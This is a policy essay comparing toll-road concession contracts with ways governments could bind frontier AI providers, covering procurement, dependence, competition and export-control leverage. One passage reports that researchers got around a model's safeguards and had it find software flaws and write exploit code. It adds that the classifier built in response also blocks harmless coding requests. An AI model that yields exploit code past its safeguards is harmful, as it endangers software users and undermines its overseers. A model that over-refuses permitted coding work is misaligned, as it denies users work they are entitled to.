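# Concession contracts with enforceable performance obligations as a model for governing frontier AI providers

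## What a concession contract is, and how governments buy frontier AI

A concession is a contract in which a public authority (the grantor) gives a private firm (the concessionaire) the right to run a public service for a fixed term. The firm invests its own money, bears the commercial risk and takes on duties that the grantor can enforce. When the term ends, the assets usually go back to the grantor. Concessions began in France, and governments in many countries have since used them for toll roads, ports, railways and water systems.

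Frontier AI providers, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and supply access to them, now work for governments too. According to the law and national security publication Lawfare, the major providers are already US federal suppliers and want more of the government's business. States have relied on powerful private suppliers before, and concession and utility law contain tools for governing them: performance obligations (measurable duties with stated consequences for breach), step-in rights (the right to take over a failing service temporarily), reversion (the return of the assets when the concession ends) and independent regulators. Whether these tools could bind a frontier AI provider depends first on what a concession is and what governments get when they buy AI.

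### The parts of a concession

The N4 toll road, which runs from Pretoria in South Africa to the port of Maputo in Mozambique, has all the usual parts of a concession. By the mid-1990s the route had decayed and neither government could afford to rebuild it, according to the Global Infrastructure Hub's case study *N4 Toll Route*. In May 1997 the two governments signed a contract with Trans African Concessions (TRAC), a company that the French builder Bouygues and two South African construction firms had set up for the project.

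TRAC received the right to design, finance, rebuild and run the road and to collect tolls on it, while the two states kept ownership. No other company received the same right, and this selectivity is part of the legal meaning of a concession. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/23/EU* (2014), which governs how member states award concessions, a scheme open to every operator that meets set conditions is not a concession.

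The right lasts 30 years. Most contracts of this kind run for 20 to 30 years, according to the World Bank's *PPP Contract Types and Terminology* (PPP stands for public-private partnership, a category that includes concessions). A firm that must maintain a road for decades has a reason to build it well, and it needs years of tolls to recover its initial spending. The Global Infrastructure Hub gives 2028 as the end of the N4 contract, while the World Bank's *Toolkit for Public-Private Partnerships in Roads & Highways* (2009) gives 2027.

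TRAC raised the money privately, 20% of it as equity and 80% as debt. The contract was worth about 3 billion rand (660 million dollars at the time), half of it for the first three and a half years of construction. Drivers repay the money through tolls, which started at 0.20 rand per kilometre for light vehicles and 0.50 for heavy ones. Tolls may rise only once a year, in line with consumer prices, so TRAC cannot charge more to make up for low traffic or more expensive materials. Traffic in Mozambique fell short of the forecast, and TRAC covered the gap with tolls from the richer South African side.

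In European Union law this exposure, called operating risk, is the main feature of a concession. The firm must face the possibility that events outside either party's control will keep it from recovering its investment and costs. A contract that guarantees enough revenue to cover both is not a concession. The N4 contract shifted less of this risk to private parties than its reputation suggests. Both governments guaranteed TRAC's debt, which was four-fifths of the financing, and according to the World Bank they also guaranteed some of the equity. TRAC carried the risk of low traffic, but its lenders carried much less of it.

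TRAC owes duties in return. The contract mostly sets standards for the condition of the road surface and leaves the design to the company. Some duties have little to do with engineering, such as the requirement that TRAC give 20% of the work on the South African side and 40% on the Mozambican side to subcontractors from historically disadvantaged communities. According to the World Bank's *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects*, French law also requires every concessionaire to keep the service continuous, treat users equally and adapt the service as needs change. The law also protects the concessionaire from new concessions that would damage its rights.

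Even a detailed contract is what economists call incomplete, meaning that it doesn't cover every problem that arises. The N4 agreement had no rules on truck loads, although overloaded trucks are a highly predictable problem on a trade route and the damage they cause was one of TRAC's major concerns. TRAC later helped the two governments set up weighing stations, and the share of overloaded vehicles fell from 23% to 9% between 2001 and 2004. The parties also amended the contract in 2004 to add the stretch from Witbank to Pretoria, a mild example of the renegotiation common in long concessions.

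When the concession ends, TRAC must return the road to the two governments under a hand-back plan, in a condition that meets engineering standards and with some design life left. Inspectors examine the road over the last three years, a period that has already begun under either end date.

The meaning of "concession" varies by jurisdiction. Chile uses the word for every public-private partnership, and Brazil only for those that users pay for in full. The European Union definition is wide in two ways that matter for AI. The public authority can be the only payer, provided that the firm's recovery of its costs depends on actual demand or supply. The authority must also get the benefit of the service but need not own the assets, so reversion of the assets to the authority is common but not required.

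### How a concession differs from its neighbours

In ordinary procurement, the government keeps the commercial risk. A road builder is paid the agreed price whether or not anyone drives on the road. A concessionaire also finances, operates and maintains what it builds, according to PPP Certification, a training guide for officials who manage partnerships.

Under the European Union directive, an authorisation, such as a licence, that a firm requests and may stop using when it likes is not a concession, because a concessionaire has committed to deliver the service on the authority's terms. This may be the most important of the distinctions for AI, since a government that depends on a model cares whether the provider may withdraw it.

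In an outright privatisation, the state sells the asset permanently and keeps, at most, the power to license the new owner. In practice, this can differ little from a concession. The World Bank's *Full Divestiture and Privatization* gives the example of England and Wales, where a privatised utility's assets have little value without a licence that the government can terminate. In 2002 Railtrack, the private owner of Britain's rail network, lost its licence after going into administration at the government's request, and its assets passed to a new operator.

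Governments regulate the rates of privately owned utilities without a contract. Investors own the power lines or pipes, and a regulator limits their prices and returns for as long as they stay in the business. PPP Certification describes the state in these sectors as a relatively passive regulator, while the grantor of a concession actively manages an agreement.

Under nationalisation, the state takes over the firm or its assets and provides the service itself, so there is no private operator to hold to a contract.

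### The routes by which frontier AI reaches a government

The United States offers the clearest view of how a government buys frontier AI, partly because a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 brought some contract terms into the open. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, set out the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

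Most federal AI purchases are commercial purchases under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying. Officials treat the model as ordinary software and start from the vendor's standard terms. Those terms include usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses or block them with technical safeguards. An agency may ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and often asks for more money.

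Agencies can have even less room than that to set terms. If an agency switches on Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini under an existing software agreement, that agreement's terms apply, and changing them would mean reopening the whole deal. If it orders from the central schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates master agreements for the rest of government, it gets the terms the GSA accepted. Part 15 of the regulation allows tailored terms on use, data and transparency, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI.

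A commercial buyer reliably gets the right to end the contract. The regulation's standard commercial clause lets the government terminate for convenience, meaning at any time and without any fault by the vendor. The government then pays for the work done and for reasonable costs that the termination caused.

The Defense Department uses "other transactions", which are agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, for research, prototypes and some production. In 2025 it signed other transactions worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The regulation supplies no default terms for these agreements, so the government can bargain for broad rights of use, the provider can bargain for restrictions, and the right to terminate depends on what the two sides agree in writing.

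The Pentagon's later dealings with two of these companies show how much negotiated positions can differ. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use wording, but says it kept full discretion over the safeguards that run alongside its model and the right to terminate if the government broke the terms. If a safeguard blocks a lawful use, which side prevails depends on contract language that Tillipman could not find in public.

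An agency can also get a model as part of another contractor's product. The agency then has a contract with the contractor but not with the AI provider, so it has no direct claim if the provider changes or withdraws the model. Its right to terminate applies to the whole product, not to the model alone. The GSA proposed to change this in a draft clause in early 2026. According to *AI for GSA Contractors*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, the draft covers companies that provide or license an AI system without being party to the contract, and it overrides their commercial terms where the two conflict. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, adds that AI companies would have to grant the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use. That would limit the provider's freedom to withdraw, but a licence to use a system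 is worth little if nobody has a duty to keep it running.

The Treasury Department has been exploring a more direct arrangement. MeriTalk reports that the department asked vendors about buying tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter use, directly from frontier AI companies so that it could adopt newer models during the contract. CDO Magazine quotes the stated aim as "direct contractual relationships" with the developers. Paying by use would expose the provider to the department's actual demand, which is one element of a concession under the European definition.

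### What a frontier AI service consists of

On all of these routes the buyer receives answers from a model, and sees little of what produces them. Six things have to be in place:

1. Model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Whoever holds them and enough computing power can run it. Providers guard them closely: OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment as cloud-only, with no models on devices in the field.
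2. The software that runs the weights. It spreads the model across many chips, handles requests from many users at once and connects the model to the tools it works with.
3. Computing power, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Providers obtain much of it from other companies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. A duty that binds only the AI provider may not reach the owner of the machines.
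4. Safeguards. Some are in the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Others are separate, such as classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and can block them. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers in its Pentagon deployment.
5. Staff, who keep the service up, investigate faults and adjust the safeguards. OpenAI has assigned employees with security clearances to its Pentagon work. Staff do not pass to the state as a road does, although they may choose to follow the work. When the Severn bridges between England and Wales left private hands in January 2018, Highways England, the state road company, offered jobs to all of the concessionaire's staff, according to the UK government's *Reduced tolls on Severn bridges begin 8 January 2018*. AI engineers have many more alternatives than toll collectors do.
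6. The ability to train the next model. This takes researchers, data, code, the results of past experiments and a great deal more computing power than answering requests does at any one moment. A government with the first five items could run the model it had. It could not replace that model with a better one.

The sixth item has no close equivalent on the N4, because a road with ten years of design life left is still useful when a newer road opens elsewhere.

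### Why present AI agreements are not concessions

Current AI supply agreements are not concessions. The state grants the provider no right the provider lacked before. OpenAI, for example, can sell the same model to banks and schools with or without a federal contract. Frontier AI providers carry heavy commercial risk, but they took it on in the world market. The state did not transfer that risk to them, and it has no claim on what their investment produces.

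Some terms in government AI contracts are enforceable, and several of them bind the buyer. Tillipman argues that the fast commercial routes leave the government poorly placed to secure audit rights, transparency, data protection and safeguards against lock-in, which a grantor would normally insist on. The government also receives no asset when an AI contract ends. An agency that terminates one for convenience stops paying and loses the service, whereas two governments will have a working road when the N4 contract expires.

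No worked-out proposal for an AI concession appears to exist, so the model has to be assembled from existing concession and utility law and from proposals that each supply a piece of it. Two such proposals exchange a public benefit for private duties. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers from liability for their customers' misuse of a model if they submit to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers that dislike the duties can stay out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a similar trade, in which companies get privileged access to government resources and officials get to see the models that companies use internally.

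Other proposals deal with structure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led partnership between allied governments and private firms for frontier AI, and *National Security Case for AI* (2024) calls for utility-style regulation alongside publicly owned AI infrastructure. On drafting, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Government AI adoption* recommends formal-relational contracts, which do not try to foresee unknowable outcomes. Of these proposals, the contract proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues comes closest to a concession's power of enforcement, because it would give an outsider the authority to stop a laboratory's work. It is the second of three steps, after laboratories voluntarily publish who holds which powers and before legislation. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories only to publish this information.

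## The argument for binding AI providers by concession

The case for a concession over frontier AI has five premises:

1. Governments come to depend on the service.
2. Competition does not discipline the providers enough.
3. The state has something to grant in return.
4. The contract can state and measure the important duties.
5. The state can respond to a breach without losing the service.

If all five are true, a concession could bind the providers. The last three, about whether the contract would work, are still open questions. A company that already sells worldwide may want nothing a state can offer, whether money, computing power or permission to release a model. It is also unclear whether a contract can define good performance for a product that changes every few months, and who would run the model if the state removed the provider.

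Governments need such a contract only when they depend on a model and have few good suppliers to choose from. Otherwise, they can stop using a bad provider or switch to another.

### Do governments depend on AI as they depend on a utility?

Lawmakers have applied utility rules to railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths without a strict test for which businesses qualify. According to Ganesh Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), these businesses tend to share three features. They provide an input to many other activities, such as electricity for factories. They sell services rather than goods, which gives them power over customers, who can't trade a service among themselves. They also face limited competition, because it may be cheapest for one or a few firms to serve everyone, the service may become more valuable as more people use it, or customers may find it too costly to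 switch.

The AI industry has four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), and the marks fit them unevenly.

Every layer of the AI industry above chips depends on them, and chipmakers face little competition. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95%. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. According to Ramzanali's testimony to Congress, TSMC's plants in Taiwan had nearly 90% of the capacity for advanced chips before the United States began to subsidise factories at home. But a chip is a good, so a ministry that owns its chips keeps them even if Nvidia stops selling to it, and is affected only when it needs new ones.

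Cloud computing, or renting machines in someone else's data centre, has all three marks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025). Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) says customers get stuck because of high capital costs and the difficulty of moving between providers. Governments are among those customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* reports that the US Defense Department depends on cloud companies.

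Models are inputs too. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026) reports that about half of the startups in two recent classes of Y Combinator, a US startup programme, were building AI applications, most of them on top of such models. Whether a model is a service depends on how its developer releases it. Customers reach a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, through an interface that the developer can shut off. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, is closer to a good, because a ministry can download it and keep running it even if the developer goes out of business. The premise about competition depends on how much competition there is among model developers, which is disputed.

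In *Up the Stack*, written in mid-2026, Narayanan and Kapur expect the strongest lock-in at the application layer, which includes chatbots and coding assistants. Applications look least like a utility at first, because many firms make them and people mostly use them as finished products. But Narayanan and Kapur argue that a customer can easily replace one model with another, while a product built on the model gathers the customer's documents, conversation history and working methods. Their extreme case is the AI agent sold as a digital worker. They think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major AI company. An agent that works with every team would store know-how the organisation has nowhere else, and they compare it to an employee whom nobody can fire. Agencies that have switched on Copilot or Gemini under an existing software agreement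 already buy at this layer.

The marks describe industries, so they can't show how far a particular government depends on AI today. A tax office that drafts letters with a model could have staff write them again next week, unless it has laid those staff off. Narayanan and Kapur describe a slower version of this problem, in which staff stay but lose the ability to work without AI. Officials and commentators worry that providers will exploit this dependence. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes an "open early / closed late" pattern, in which a provider gives generous access at first and tightens its terms once customers would find it expensive to leave.

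Technical progress could also weaken agencies' dependence on providers. *Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, predicts that customers will have less reason to pay providers as AI becomes cheap enough to own and run. That is plausible for drafting letters but less so for work such as cyber defence, where an agency needs a model at least as good as its opponent's. The premise about dependence is therefore a forecast for most agencies, and a fairly safe one for those that hand over whole tasks and drop the staff who used to do them.

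### Does competition discipline the providers?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, this means C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) whenever two firms split Q into Q₁ and Q₂. The market for AI models seems to fit this definition. Suppose training a model costs F and answering each query costs c. One firm that answers Q queries spends F + cQ. Two firms that share those queries together spend 2F + cQ, so the second firm adds F to the total cost without producing any more answers.

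Supporters of regulation also argue that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users, and that people who are used to one system don't want to learn another. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* gives both as reasons why the market could tip towards monopoly or oligopoly, even though AI models gain less than social media from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. The cost of entry also deters even very rich companies. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* gives the example of Apple, which chose to rely on Google's models rather than spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its own.

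The main reply is Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review. They accept that training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, but argue that what matters is how large the training cost is compared with demand. They roughly estimate that training a leading model costs $1 billion and answering queries costs $5 billion, against revenue of more than $10 billion.

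On those figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, and two firms would need $7 billion. The market still meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but the second firm adds only a sixth to the cost. Revenue of $10 billion would pay for five training runs. The calculation leaves out research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money, which they blame mostly on spending for growth. The result would also change if training costs rose faster than revenue.

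Their stronger argument is that training costs fall quickly over time. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen this fast in the nineteenth century, they argue, a rival could have waited a few years, built the same line cheaply and competed on price.

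Something like this happened with GPT-4, which cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. By late 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that this figure excludes the research that made the cheap run possible, but later developers can use the published method without paying for that research.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leaders much advantage. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on good practice problems than on a large number of users. Narayanan and Kapur agree that the data advantage hasn't appeared yet, but warn that it still could, because a provider would need only one customer in each sector willing to let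 it train on their private records.

The evidence on the current market supports parts of both positions:

- **Leading providers.** Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant developers, and these three still had the strongest public models in December 2026. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that give Anthropic 40% of spending on access to models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Three firms therefore took 88%. But OpenAI alone had half the market at the end of 2023, so a leader can lose its position within two years.
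- **Prices.** Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens, with its more capable successor GPT-5, which cost $1.25 when it came out in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapur reported in 2026 that token prices were still falling rapidly. An agency's total bill can rise all the same if it hands more work to agents, which use many more tokens than a chatbot does.
- **Open-weight models.** Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind the frontier, and in late 2026 the best of them still trailed by some months. Most of the best now come from Chinese developers, which limits their use as a fallback for governments that won't run Chinese models. Narechania and Sitaraman add that an open model still needs chips and cloud computing, where competition is weaker.

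These facts make a lasting monopoly over models look unlikely. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that short monopolies can also do harm. In what they call a serial monopoly, each leader has market power for a few months after a major release, and small advantages may compound. Their concern is reasonable for a startup whose product needs the best model, but it matters less to a government department that could do its work with last year's.

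Almost all of this evidence is about price and quality, while the recent disputes between governments and providers have been about terms. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's wording, OpenAI accepted it, so competition gave the buyer most of what it wanted. But the Pentagon is an unusually attractive customer, and even it did not get control of OpenAI's safeguards. A small country's health ministry would have less bargaining power, and any customer has less once its staff have built their work around one company's agents. The premise about competition is weak for access to a model and much stronger for products that customers can't easily leave.

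Too much competition can also hurt customers. Narayanan and Kapur argue that companies selling nearly identical models will push prices down to the cost of running them, leaving little to repay the investment. They estimate that with a 5% profit margin the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover its projected infrastructure spending within five years. Many railway companies went bankrupt under similar pressure. If competition drives a government's AI provider out of business, the government has the same problem as if the provider had refused to serve it.

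### One provider or the whole sector

Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding agent, shows the risk of depending on one provider. By default, the agent used an Anthropic model that Windsurf had adapted. When reports spread that OpenAI might buy the company, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help a competitor. Losing access disrupted Windsurf even though other good models existed. As Ramzanali and Rajan point out, Anthropic also sold a coding agent of its own.

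A concession suits this kind of dependence because it names one firm and can require that firm to give notice, keep the service going and accept a temporary takeover if it fails.

Dependence on the whole sector is a different problem, because no other supplier can step in. India is an example. *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the United States was extending its strategic controls from chips to frontier models. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) calls access to these models "geopolitically charged" and urges India to ask what it could build that the world needs. If Washington banned the export, an Indian concession with an American provider would not help much, since the provider would have to obey its own government. Putting the same duties in contracts with all three leading providers would not help either.

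A financial crash could also hit every provider at once. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 paper on this risk, whose proposals include turning stranded data centres into a public cloud. Creating one would need legislation and public money.

The United States needs a concession least because it can pass laws that bind all three leading providers. Other governments need a concession more but have less power to enforce it.

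A concession can also deepen dependence on one provider. If a government gives a single company an exclusive right for many years, government staff will build their work around that company's models and rivals will stop competing for the work. Goldstein and Salib object to utility regulation of AI partly for this reason, even when firms bid for the monopoly. They also suggest that some market power is useful, because a few months of high profits reward the company that produced the best model before fast followers compete those profits away. This is a good argument against capping prices, but it has little force against a duty to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model.

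### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership closer in structure to a concession than any other existing design. The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading companies would pool money to build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield's main analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, in which one country leads, the others pay for different levels of access and private contractors do the work.

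The partnership would start with a pilot and then grow by one generation of chips and models every year or two. If that went well, the remaining private projects would join, though Belfield would not ban them. The makers of the most advanced chips would sell to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, for a set period.

Some of the partnership's models could then go to "licensed entities" in each member country, either companies or public agencies, which would hold the weights, adapt them to local needs and sell access. Belfield compares these entities to nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it.

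A licensed entity resembles a concessionaire, since the state chooses it to run a service in a defined territory under supervision. But the duties Belfield describes concern security, such as preventing dangerous modifications and copying of the weights. He proposes no duty to keep the service running or to treat users equally, and no fixed term or handback. Governments would also pay for much of the training, whereas a concession normally starts with private money.

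Belfield scores the partnership against private and national projects on seven properties. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and resistance to misuse, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The scores are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Members would depend less on any one company, because a local entity that held the weights could keep running them, but more on the US government, which Belfield expects to make the main decisions. Allies could object or leave, but would probably have no vote. The partnership would also remove much of today's competition, since it could reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one. Belfield recognises this as a concentration of power and would rely on Congress and the courts to check it.

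The United States and a few allies would hold the companies to the arrangement through their joint control of the chip supply. A government outside that group would need some other way to make a provider sign.

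## What a government can grant or withhold

TRAC accepted toll limits, subcontracting quotas and a handback inspection because it wanted the right to collect tolls between Pretoria and Maputo, which only two governments could grant. The firm in any concession similarly takes on duties in return for a route, a port or an exclusive territory, and it meets them partly because the grantor could take the right away.

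An AI provider does not need a concession to reach its customers. A government that wanted a provider to accept performance obligations could offer its own spending, access to classified networks and data, land and power for data centres, or permission to release and export a model.

### Government revenue

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. According to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, $100 million is about 0.15% of its annual revenue of $68 billion.

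A performance deduction would take only part of that. If the Pentagon docked 10% for poor service, Anthropic would lose $10 million a year, or about 80 minutes of revenue. TRAC exists to run one road, so a 10% cut in its tolls would reduce its income by 10%.

The Pentagon's $100 million agreement was worth a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the two sides signed it. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure for a year earlier, which implies about $2.6 billion for the same months of 2025. On that basis, the agreement was worth about 3% of a year's revenue at signing. That share fell by roughly 95% in a year, and a deduction fixed in dollars would have shrunk just as fast relative to revenue.

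A 10% deduction would cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue only if a government spent $6.8 billion a year with the company, which is a tenth of its revenue. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, reports that no customer supplied more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the government would have to at least match the company's largest customer.

Governments can also hurt a company's other sales. Anthropic told investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). When the Pentagon excluded the company in early 2026, it also wanted defence contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the department. That demand put much more revenue at risk than the loss of the agreement did.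 Even so, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded the $16.2 billion it brought in during the first half of the year. Courts issued conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's measure, so this is an imperfect test of what a full exclusion would cost.

### Classified networks, land and power

Access to a government's classified networks resembles a concession right because only the government can grant it. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to gain access, with models in use since June 2024, though Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, dates the authorisation to July 2025 in *Who Governs the Machine?*. The Pentagon has not kept access exclusive, and a company on the network has only one kind of customer there, so access is worth little beyond the revenue it brings. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June, about three and a half months after its break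 with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models.

Classified data might be worth more, since few other collections cover weapons, intelligence and military logistics in such detail. But a company could hardly sell the public a model trained on secrets, so any improvement would have to stay in a separate government version and out of the company's commercial products.

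Land and electricity most resemble what governments have traditionally granted in concessions. Both are scarce and tied to a location, and the state controls permits and often the grid connection. Anthropic needs a great deal of both, having committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. A government could lease a site on condition that the tenant reserves part of the site's computing power for public services in an emergency.

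The tenant of a data-centre site is often a cloud or data-centre company, so the duty would bind the owner of the machines and not the AI provider. A provider can also answer the same queries from another data centre, and many governments are competing to host one. A government does have leverage over a site that is already running, but using it would give the state the machines without the AI model that runs on them.

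### Permission to release a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack.

Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Without a licence, Anthropic could no longer give access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review of the summer. Because Anthropic could not check its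 customers' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had made its own assessment. He added that a letter like the government's did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

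On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In return, according to DW's summary of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is longer and includes early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them and computing power for government research. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. Lutnick can reimpose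 the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, but he has not defined either condition.

Control over permission gives a government much more leverage than control over money. If the two models brought in only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, each week offline would cost the company about $130 million at the third-quarter pace, more than the Pentagon agreement could pay it in a year. A long ban would do more damage because, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), investors value Anthropic and OpenAI on the expectation that the whole world will adopt their newest models.

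The Pentagon ended its business with Anthropic and still could not get the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Through export controls, the Commerce Department got new safeguards and a list of promises in 18 days. This comparison overstates how effective the export controls were, because Anthropic already wanted strong safeguards and had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. It therefore gave up less in June than the Pentagon had asked for in February.

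OpenAI came under similar control without an export ban. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, and it called the reviews unsustainable. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that by July both companies also needed White House approval for the lists of partners who got early access to their cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

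Officials meanwhile turned these decisions into a system. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary review in which developers would show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Fried describes the review as a requirement, which misstates the order's text but is fairly close to the practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the review.

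The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August and did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it would exempt lower-cost open models. The exemption makes practical sense, because a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not.

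In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system, although the review was still officially voluntary. Outsiders still did not know which models the review covered, who could read it, or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

Like concessions, these arrangements grant a right, impose duties in return and set a penalty for breach, but they lack a fixed term, measurable standards and published rules for revoking the right. Officials designed them to prevent misuse, so the companies have no duty to keep serving anyone. European Union law would probably class a permission that any qualifying company can get as an authorisation, whose holder may stop providing the service when it likes. Revoking a model's permission would also be a poor penalty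 for bad service, because the government would cut off its own agencies along with everyone else.

### Granting and compelling

Before June, Anthropic could release a model worldwide without anyone's permission. The Commerce Department took that freedom away and then returned it with conditions, which is closer to compulsion than to a grant. TRAC, by contrast, had no right to collect tolls on the N4 until the two governments offered it one, and it could have declined. If review before release becomes routine, permission will look more like an ordinary grant, because companies will plan for it before they spend money on training.

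The best-known power in the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other work. The Act also lets the government offer loans and purchase commitments, so one statute provides both compulsion and incentives. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers every few years. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act during its dispute with Anthropic.

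It is unclear how far a priority order would reach. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject one if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. A provider could argue that its usage restrictions are regular terms, and that a model without safeguards is a product it does not sell. The government could reply that the weights are the same and only the settings differ.

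Even a successful order would cover only what the company can already do. It could give the government priority access to the current model, but it would give the company no reason to invest in a better one. Under a concession, a firm spends its own money on a service that does not exist yet, and firms do that only when they expect to gain from it.

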